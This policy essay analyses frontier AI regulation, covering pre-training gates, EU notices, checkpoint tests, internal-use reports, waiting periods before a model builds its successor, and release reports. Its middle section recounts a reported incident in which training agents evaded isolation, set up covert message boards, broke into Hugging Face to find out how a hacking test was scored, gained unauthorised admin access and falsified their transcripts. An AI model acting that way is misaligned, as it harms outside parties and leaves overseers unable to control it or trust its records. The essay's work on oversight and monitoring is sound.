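California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. The developer would have to give the state attorney general a copy of the protocol and publish a redacted version.

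Earlier drafts of SB 1047 relied more on forecasts. According to *thoughts on sb 1047*, a forum post, one draft also covered models below 10^26 FLOP if their developers expected them to perform as well as a model of that size in 2024. The purpose was to keep up with better algorithms. The drafts also had a "limited duty exemption", which spared a developer most of the duties if it could show that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. The post calls the removal of this exemption regrettable because it raised costs without improving safety. But a company that wanted the exemption would have had an incentive to forecast a weak model.

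The final bill was also hard to enforce before any harm occurred. Lawmakers had amended it so that the attorney general could seek most penalties only for violations that had caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that filed a poor protocol and then trained a harmless model would probably have paid no penalty.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest models and applied strict standards to even their most basic functions, whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's main author, replied that leading AI researchers had helped write it and that calling it unempirical was absurd. He also said that the veto message criticised the bill both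 for going too far and for not going far enough, and that nobody can enforce the companies' voluntary promises.

Wiener was right about the promises, but he did not answer Newsom's objection about small, dangerous models. Neither man said much about timing. Even so, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the duties that applied before training. Newsom signed it a year later.

### Europe's two-week notice

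Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or after it becomes known that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because training takes a lot of planning and they reserve the computing power in advance. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate whether a model will pass the threshold before a large pretraining run begins.

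The deadline depends on when the company decides the size of the training run. If Larch's developer approves a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 September, it must notify the Commission by 15 September, about two weeks before training starts. If it settles the size only on 24 September, the deadline is 8 October, a week after training starts.

The developer could also start with a budget of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which needs no notice, and decide on 10 October to extend the run because the early results look good. Larch would then pass 10^25 FLOP on 15 October, but the notice wouldn't be due until 24 October, less than two weeks before pretraining ends.

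The notice must include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold, which is mostly an estimate of compute. It doesn't have to include a risk assessment, and the developer can keep training after sending it. But a company that follows the Code of Practice must complete its safety framework within four weeks of the notice. The Commission then knows what the company plans to test and which results the company would find worrying, possibly before training ends.

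### From notice to risk assessment

Several proposals would require more than a notice. The most gradual is in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Companies would start by notifying the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more dangerous, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a safety case. The assessment would cover the model's expected abilities and risks, the company's information security, and its testing plans. Outside assessors could comment on the assessment or carry it out themselves.

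Later still, each run might need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. This would be an approval gate like the training authorization in *Certified Safe*. Belfield doubts that sharing a risk assessment would burden companies much, because they assess the risks of such an expensive run anyway.

His other phases would make this gate harder to avoid. Security rules would become stricter, following a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. At the third level, which no AI company had reached in 2024, a company can probably keep out criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Auditors would look for secret training runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported run. Governments could also bar companies from stockpiling advanced chips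 unless they joined the scheme. The last phase covers permission to release a model.

The plan assumes that frontier runs are huge and visible, and that only a few companies can do them once or twice a year. That was a fair description of pretraining in 2024, but it fits reinforcement learning less well. OpenAI paused and restarted several such runs in August 2026 alone, and a regulator who had to approve each of them would need answers within days.

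The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, also wants notice before training. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* supports a Senate bill that would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI, but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. Without such disclosure, the government can't be sure what companies are building until they release it.

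Amodei (2026), the head of a leading developer, called for a similar rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November. It lists risk assessment first among five principles for legislation. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks from a new model's alignment, monitoring and security before they trained it or used it internally. Regulators could block training if they judged the risks unacceptable. Amodei's essay also proposes a waiting period before a powerful model helps to build its successor.

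A power to block training is of little use if the developer can start on the day it files its assessment, because the model may already be trained by the time an official has read the document. Any bill based on the essay would therefore need to say how long the developer must wait, and whether it may start if officials haven't responded by then.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, supports independent audits of these assessments but asks who would decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough. He can't think of a specification that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate one as its real policy. This is a bigger problem before training than after it, because an auditor can't yet repeat tests on the model and can only challenge a forecast with another forecast.

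Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies where AI may be heading, rejected case-by-case regulation. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams (2026), they argued that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them, noting that the only federal bill the company had supported so far contained none of them.

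### Anthropic's delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main reasons were to better protect the weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

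Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mathur adds that the company now assesses the safety of major new training methods before it uses them, including how easily people can monitor the resulting model.

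Six weeks is a significant delay if, as Amodei wrote, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also shows that a developer can find good reasons to wait without forecasting what the model will be able to do, because Anthropic could count and fix its security holes before training a model that someone might steal.

Alignment is harder to judge in advance. A company can improve its training data and the tasks it sets in reinforcement learning, but it can't confirm that these changes have worked until it has trained the model. Anthropic also decides for itself when it has done enough, and it could change its mind if a competitor pulled ahead. A company that delays pretraining can still make its existing models more capable through reinforcement learning.

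### The Sanders-Casar pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would stop all training above a compute threshold until the government was ready to review it. It would also permanently outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce both measures.

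The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes the House version, H.R. 10538. The bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the secretary of a new department would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that wasn't already released. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules.

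Accounts of the next step differ slightly. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions federal approval before deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) says companies would also need authorization to develop qualifying models, which would put an approval gate before training. In their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar promise "model review processes" for both development and deployment. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its right to operate.

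Under the pause, Larch's developer could not start its planned run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither could any other company planning a run of that size, whatever its forecasts or security. Nobody would have to judge thin evidence while the pause lasted. But the threshold is low enough to cover many existing models. If the ban on modification has no exception for repairs, it would prevent companies from retraining those models to fix a dangerous fault.

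How long the pause lasted would depend on how quickly the government acted, and companies couldn't shorten it through assessments or security measures. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller agency, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and the Senate didn't confirm a director until 2013. A president who disliked the new department could prolong the pause by not appointing people to it. Supporters of the bill might not mind, since they think a long pause is safer than a hasty review.

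The bill was still in committee in November. Democrats won control of both houses that month, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original backers, called for a pause on "day 1" of the new Congress. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027, and President Trump could veto it. The Standard notes that one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

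### Cheap to stop, hard to judge

The main argument for a gate before training is that stopping a project costs least then. At $2 per chip-hour, Larch's pretraining costs about $33 million and its reinforcement learning another $111 million. If a regulator stops the project in September, the developer keeps nearly all of this money and can use the chips for something else. By March it has spent the whole $144 million, and customers may be waiting. American weapons programmes show how hard it is to cancel a project so late. In September there are also no weights to steal and no staff who rely on Larch for their work.

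But in September the regulator has little reason to single out Larch. Its developer forecasts a moderate improvement in hacking, and most other frontier developers would probably file a similar forecast. If the regulator refuses every run with such a forecast, it blocks a lot of harmless models, and nobody will ever find out which they were. If it approves them all, it also approves Larch. Low costs don't make up for this, because a refusal also takes away the model's benefits, which are just as hard to predict.

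A regulator can avoid part of the problem by judging the developer's preparations instead of the model. It could assume that any model above a certain size may turn out as dangerous as the top of the plausible range, and require security to match. For Larch, that would mean protecting the weights against professional hackers even though the forecast is moderate. The Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities work in a similar way. The drawback is that developers of harmless models have to pay for the same protection.

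This approach also answers some of Westover and Sheffield's objection, since the regulator doesn't need to know what a particular model will do. It can refuse permission because an intruder could copy the weights, because nobody at the company has the authority to halt a run, or because the planned tests would miss an obvious danger. It can also make the stopping rule a condition of permission, so that Larch's developer has to pause when a checkpoint does much better than forecast. The regulator still couldn't tell in September whether Larch will follow its instructions, and a company could meet every condition and still train a model that disobeys.

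The gate would also have to cover reinforcement learning, including new runs on an old base model. Reinforcement learning uses more than three-quarters of Larch's compute and produces most of its skill at hacking.

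## Reports during training and internal use

Under most of these laws, a developer can go for months after it starts training a model without telling an authority anything about that model. A report just before release would be soon enough to address harm from customers, but other harms can occur long before then. Thieves can copy the weights, staff can give the model privileged work, and the model can do damage during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused this last kind of harm when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

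### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the attack to a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never meant to release this model, so a gate before release would not have applied to it.

The company trained the model with reinforcement learning in May and June. Many of the agents weren't allowed to use the internet or talk to one another, but they could install software from a shared store on OpenAI's network. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried to access the internet, failed, and happened to leave a file in the store. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, using the store as a message board.

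OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of what followed:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one team saw the message board and some of the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the software store during a hacking test | Traced an alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
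| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline, tightened the controls and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | Had not yet noticed |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Had not yet noticed |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up an alert, began stopping the tests, and told Hugging Face and then the public |

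The hacking test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible. The company had switched off the filters it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July attack for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation that studies how to control AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that its models had never solved.

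Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the test's published description and expected the scorer to check how they obtained each flag. The agents broke into another company, and Wijk and colleagues think they did so mainly to look for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how the agents obtained the flags, so the break-in did not raise their score.

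Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and took part anyway. One held back until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to join. The agents that took part ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at 7–13 July. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they say the agents were often unreliable. The account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI, though it reflects poorly on the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. One team had seen the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders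 handling the outage on 5 July didn't know it existed or understand why it mattered.

A duty to report containment failures could have applied in late May, on 27 June or on 5 July. It might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's responders knew about the message board in June and let the test continue. But an outside official, who would not have needed the test results, could have asked why supposedly isolated agents were writing to each other.

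### Testing checkpoints

Developers can look for such problems by testing checkpoints. They have to choose when to test during training, what to measure, and which results should interrupt the run.

Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, would spend 35 days in pretraining on its 20,000 chips and 116 days in reinforcement learning. If pretraining starts on 1 October, reinforcement learning starts around 5 November and ends around 1 March. Suppose the developer tests checkpoints a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through reinforcement learning, and has promised to pause if Larch solves half of a set of hacking tasks.

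| Checkpoint | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 4 December | 20% |
| 2 January | 36% |
| 31 January | 52% |

If the improvement is steady, Larch passes 50% around 27 January, and the developer finds out four days later. With slightly different timing, Larch could have trained for four weeks beyond the limit before anyone tested it. The developer can avoid this by setting the alarm lower:

alarm level = limit − (expected rise per day × days between tests)

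Larch improves by 16 percentage points between tests, so the alarm should be set at 34%. The run then stops at the January test, halfway through, before Larch reaches the limit. If the developer tested weekly instead, it could set the alarm at about 46% and interrupt fewer harmless runs, but its evaluators would have much less time for each test.

Compute would be a poor guide to when to test here. A rule that required a test after every fourfold increase in compute, counted from the end of pretraining, would first require one at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Larch would reach that around 17 February, with 90% of its reinforcement learning finished.

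The tests also have to cover behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and sent unauthorised messages as training went on. Tests at several checkpoints might have shown this trend in June. However, OpenAI found it using monitoring tools it had improved after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

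Test results also depend on the conditions in which the model runs. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A model can therefore look safe in a test of the finished product and still behave badly inside the company, where staff may run it without those protections. Checkpoint tests need to include the conditions in which the developer trains the model and uses it internally.

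Some events should be reported before the next checkpoint. If an agent leaves its test environment, tampers with its scoring or disables the monitoring, the developer has to know within minutes. OpenAI already had programs that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on the July evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

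OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the on-call staff saw no need to stop, and the test went on. Under the new rule, the same uncertainty would lead to a pause if OpenAI classed the alert as among the most severe.

Monitoring depends on accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents falsified parts of the record so that it showed a different command from the one they had run. All the cases the investigators saw were small, but a company could still unknowingly send a regulator a false report, so reviewers should also have records that the model can't change.

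### Europe's trigger points

The lighter evaluations in the EU Code of Practice come closest to a requirement for checkpoint tests. Signatories run them throughout a model's life, at trigger points they set in advance. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If the results suggest that the risk has changed, the signatory has to look more closely or repeat the full risk assessment.

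The company must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, which it gives to the European Commission's AI Office. Larch's developer might choose the end of pretraining, every fourth week of reinforcement learning, the first use by staff, and any decision to give the model internet access. Once the AI Office has this list, the developer can't quietly postpone a test because it expects bad results. If the list has too few trigger points, officials can object while Larch is still in training.

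The Code doesn't require the developer to report its results to the AI Office at each trigger point. The AI Office normally receives a full account in the Model Report, which the developer submits when it releases the model. The developer therefore still decides alone whether a worrying result during training should interrupt the run.

A trigger tied to internet access would have helped at OpenAI only if the company had known that its agents had access. The European rules might not have covered the research model, because they apply to models that companies put on the market, and the AI Act's preamble largely excludes models used purely for internal processes. The rules would cover other OpenAI models, including the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that the company sells.

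### Safety cases for continuing a run

OpenAI's response to the break-in shows what a gate in the middle of training might look like. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened the isolation of its training systems, ran attack exercises against them and extended its monitoring. It kept larger runs for future versions of Astra, including the largest it had planned, on hold for longer.

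During the hold, OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and evaluations. OpenAI said it wanted to see how the models behaved and check that the safeguards worked before resuming the large run. It restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but still held back some smaller experimental runs. The end of the hold therefore depended on conditions rather than a date, but OpenAI set those conditions and judged whether it had met them.

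In September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to make a safety case before continuing frontier reinforcement learning runs. Larch's developer might have to argue on 2 January that another four weeks of training would be acceptably safe. It could offer as evidence that skilled hackers with Larch's help had failed to escape the training environment, that the monitors had caught most of the bad behaviour that staff planted in test transcripts, and that a named person could stop the run at any hour. The developer would also have to specify when the case would expire, for example if Larch's score rose above 50% or Larch received a new tool.

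A safety case can still be wrong. OpenAI had tested and validated its test environment before July, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. A safety case written in June would probably have cited those tests, and a reviewer might well have accepted them. However, a careful reviewer could have noticed that the monitors weren't running on the hacking evaluations.

The requirements that allowed the August restart didn't end OpenAI's problems. In September, an internal model bypassed security safeguards and got unauthorised internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A legal requirement would impose the same constraint on its American rivals, and someone outside the company would have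 to be satisfied before a run resumed.

### Summaries of internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for oversight of internal use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published it in April 2025, more than a year before the break-in. The paper argues that a leading company could use its best models for AI research and keep the results to itself. Outsiders would see only the weaker models on sale, and could badly misjudge how fast the company was moving.

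Stix and colleagues worried that a model with aims of its own could use its role in research to gain resources and influence its successors, until people could no longer correct it. They also worried that the people running the company could build up enormous economic or political power before a government noticed. Many other industries, they pointed out, regulate dangerous materials and prototypes long before anyone sells a product. They wanted companies to test models for deceptive scheming before internal use, write down who may use them and for what, set up an internal oversight body, and share selected information with governments.

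In 2025 these scenarios were mostly hypothetical, but there is now better evidence that models speed up their developers' research. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. The company says that it and its competitors should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement in public. Both the figure and the company's position support the paper's claim that a company's most important use of a model may be one that customers never see, though neither is evidence about hidden aims or a seizure of power.

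California's SB 53 was the first American law to require regular reports on internal use. Large developers have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models, normally every three months.

The law sets few requirements for the summary's contents. The developer must explain in its public safety framework how it assesses and manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The summary covers whatever assessments the company has made. A useful summary for Larch would name the teams using the model, list the systems it can change, give the latest test results and describe any attempt to evade monitoring. But a one-page statement that the company found no material risk might also comply.

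The public doesn't see the summaries. Developers submit them confidentially, the office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the state's public records law exempts the summaries. This makes it easier for companies to describe security weaknesses frankly, but it also prevents outside researchers from pointing out a bad assessment. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The office can't respond to a summary by ordering the company to stop using a model.

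Because Illinois's SB 315 closely follows California's law, its reports on internal use are likely to share these limits. A developer covered in both states will presumably want to send both the same summary, which would give Illinois officials little information that California's don't already have.

A quarterly summary can miss the important events, as the Hugging Face case shows. If summaries were due on 30 June and 30 September, one written in late June could include the message board only if the team that saw it had told the people writing the summary. At OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board. The next summary would come eleven weeks after the break-in. A company might also argue that a model under test isn't in "internal use", which the Californian law doesn't define.

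SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. It is unclear whether this covers agents that broke out of a hacking test and falsified their transcripts. A clearer rule would require a report whenever a model gets unauthorised access to the internet or to another organisation's systems, even if no one is hurt.

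### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Even a good report on internal use may arrive after the company has started using the model to develop its successor. Amodei therefore proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, alongside his call for risk assessments before training. A company that finishes a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could make it much longer.

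That power would make the proposal similar to a waiting-period gate. The wait would let evaluators test the new model while older, better-understood models did the research.

Anthropic has announced a shorter version for itself. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company "will adopt, as an experiment", a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, researchers can't use the new model to improve the abilities of later ones, but staff can still use it for alignment, security and safety work. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

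As of the start of December, Anthropic had announced this policy for future models, and neither account named a model that the company had held back under it. Anthropic has also postponed its next pretraining run to January, so it could be some time before the company first applies the policy, unless more reinforcement learning produces a qualifying model sooner.

The effect of a wait depends on how long a generation normally takes and how much work continues in the meantime. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each new generation. If all work towards the next one stops for w days, a generation takes 120 + w days. If older models and human researchers can keep going at a fraction f of the normal speed, the wait costs only (1 − f) × w days:

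reduction in pace = (1 − f) × w ÷ (120 + (1 − f) × w)

| Length of wait | Work stops completely (f = 0) | Work continues at half speed (f = 0.5) | Work continues at 80% speed (f = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 60 days | 33% | 20% | 9% |
| 90 days | 43% | 27% | 13% |

The first column of results is an upper limit, because no company would have all its researchers stop work. A finding by METR gives a rough idea of f. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

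If that is right, Anthropic without any AI help would still move at a little over half its current speed. During a wait it would keep all its older models, so f should be higher than that, and a 90-day wait would probably slow it by less than 27%. This is a crude calculation from an uncertain estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The effect of a wait would grow if companies relied more on their newest models, which is the situation the speed limit is meant for.

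### Objections to the wait

Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He calculates that if six more generations separate today's models from one that people can't stop, Anthropic's policy would delay that model by 6 × 14 = 84 days, and by less if there is any progress during each wait. On the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would delay it by 540 days, or about a year and a half. He would rather Anthropic stopped altogether, whatever its competitors did. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

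Two weeks may be too short even if Häggström's forecast is wrong. OpenAI needed about that long just to harden its systems after an incident, and held its largest run for longer. Amodei replies that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The delay gives evaluators a chance to catch obvious problems, but probably not subtle ones that appear only after weeks of real work, like the failures OpenAI found during limited internal use of its long-task model.

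The rule also needs to define a new model. A company that improves a model by 5% every fortnight might never produce one with "significantly greater capabilities" than the one before. A regulator could compare each version with the last one that went through a wait, so that small improvements add up. The ban would also need to start with the first checkpoint that qualifies. If it started only when training ended, a nearly finished Larch could spend January and February designing its successor, and then stop for 14 days in March. The ban would have to cover training data that the new model writes for an older one, too.

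The exemption for safety work is harder to define. If Larch finds a way to stop agents from cheating in reinforcement learning, its successor will be both better behaved and more capable, because it will learn from tasks it has actually solved. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. The essay suggests that an evaluator could decide instead. A simpler safeguard would be to let only named safety teams run the new model during the wait, on separate computers, and bar them from passing its code or data to the teams building the next model. But this would also delay safety improvements that the next model needs.

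Without outside checks, nobody would know whether a company had kept to the wait. Tech Trenches notes that the essay doesn't provide for anyone to verify Anthropic's 14-day wait or to publish a log of which jobs used the model. Regulators could require such a log, and embedded evaluators could compare it with the computing records. That comparison would catch a research team that ran thousands of jobs on the new model, but not a researcher who asked it for one idea and typed it into another system.

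A national law also wouldn't bind developers abroad. If American companies moved 20% more slowly and Chinese companies didn't, the American lead would shrink. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Over a year, a 20% slowdown would make them lose about two and a half months of progress at the old pace, which is much of a six-month lead. The effect could be smaller if Chinese developers were partly copying American advances. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports at the same time, to keep the lead from disappearing.

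Finally, a fixed wait can end before anyone has learned enough, or delay a harmless model needlessly. A regulator could keep the 60 or 90 days as a minimum and also require a safety case for using the model to develop its successor. Developers would then need approval as well as having to wait, so the agency would need enough staff to review each case before the minimum wait ended.

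## Reports before public release

A company that is ready to release a model can test the finished product instead of forecasting what it will do, so most frontier AI laws require their most detailed report at this stage. In Europe and the three American states, the developer may submit or publish that report on the day it releases the model, without waiting for a regulator to respond. China requires companies to wait for a decision before they launch.

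### Europe's Model Report

A company that follows the EU Code of Practice has to write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the European market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the rules.

The report begins by describing the model, including how the company trained it, what it can do and how it differs from the company's other models. The company must also describe how people use the model to develop or test other models. It must provide the standing instructions it gives the model (the "system prompt") and list the topics on which the model should refuse to help.

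The risk analysis covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each, the company works out how the harm could happen and estimates its likelihood and severity, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It then compares the risk with its safeguards working to the risk when testers have drawn out as much of the model's ability as they can.

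The company must include every test result that helps to explain these risks, and describe how it ran and scored each test. It must also attach at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use these to catch mistakes that don't show in the score, such as a marking program that rejected correct answers because of their layout. But they can easily miss such mistakes with only five examples. If 10% of the answers have the wrong mark, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, with five examples and over 99% with 50. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for more examples, and should for the tests that matter most.

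Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too. They should get adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company can skip outside testing if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Some in industry objected to an earlier draft, arguing that such access went far beyond normal practice and that outside research and rewards for finding faults after release should count instead. That would be cheaper, but it would reveal dangerous abilities only after customers could use them.

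The most important part of the report is the company's reasons for going ahead. The company must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, and state how much margin for error it has allowed and what would make its argument fail. It must also explain how it reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. This part of the report comes close to a safety case. The report also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, which gives the AI Office some advance notice.

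The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer, but must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risks, such as a much more efficient training method. Officials could get the company's reasons on the day of release but most of the evidence three weeks later, when many people are already using the model.

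A company that follows the Code may release a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. The company judges this itself, using criteria from its own safety framework. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval, so this is a report-only gate.

### California's transparency report

California's report is much shorter and goes to the public. Under SB 53, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer has to publish seven items when it releases a model:

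- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

None of these items concerns danger, but large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They can put everything in a "system card", the document companies already tend to publish about a new model's abilities and tests.

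SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test, and a company that used no outside evaluators only has to say so. The company can also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years, but it doesn't have to send the original to the state at release. California officials therefore see the same published information as the public, apart from the confidential summaries they receive about internal use.

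### New York's abandoned ban

New York nearly had a stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human intervention. The bill also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

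"Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as developing or testing it. The ban could therefore have applied if staff used a dangerous model to run ordinary business systems, even if no customer had access to it.

Under the ban, the developer would have been the first to judge what risk was reasonable, and would not have needed approval to release. But the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release, which would have been a real threat to a company with a weak case.

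Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes replaced the original text with one based largely on California's law, dropping the ban and the duty to keep repeatable test records. In the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the release report has the same contents as California's, and "deploy" covers only giving a model to third parties.

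The new text is broader in some ways. It covers risks to more than 50 people instead of at least 100. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the new text also drops a requirement for cases where someone else misuses the model, which was that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A developer must therefore consider more risks in its report, but New York no longer forbids it to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

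Four months before the repeal, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised New York's ban in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and said Congress should copy it. The group argued that the ban would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect people. Without the ban, a company can honestly report a serious danger and release the model anyway.

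The ban's weakness was the word "unreasonable". Courts routinely judge reasonableness in negligence cases, but usually after someone has been hurt and they can examine what went wrong. A judge deciding whether to block a release would have had to choose between the company's experts and the state's, with no injury to examine and no agreed standard for how much help with a weapon is too much.

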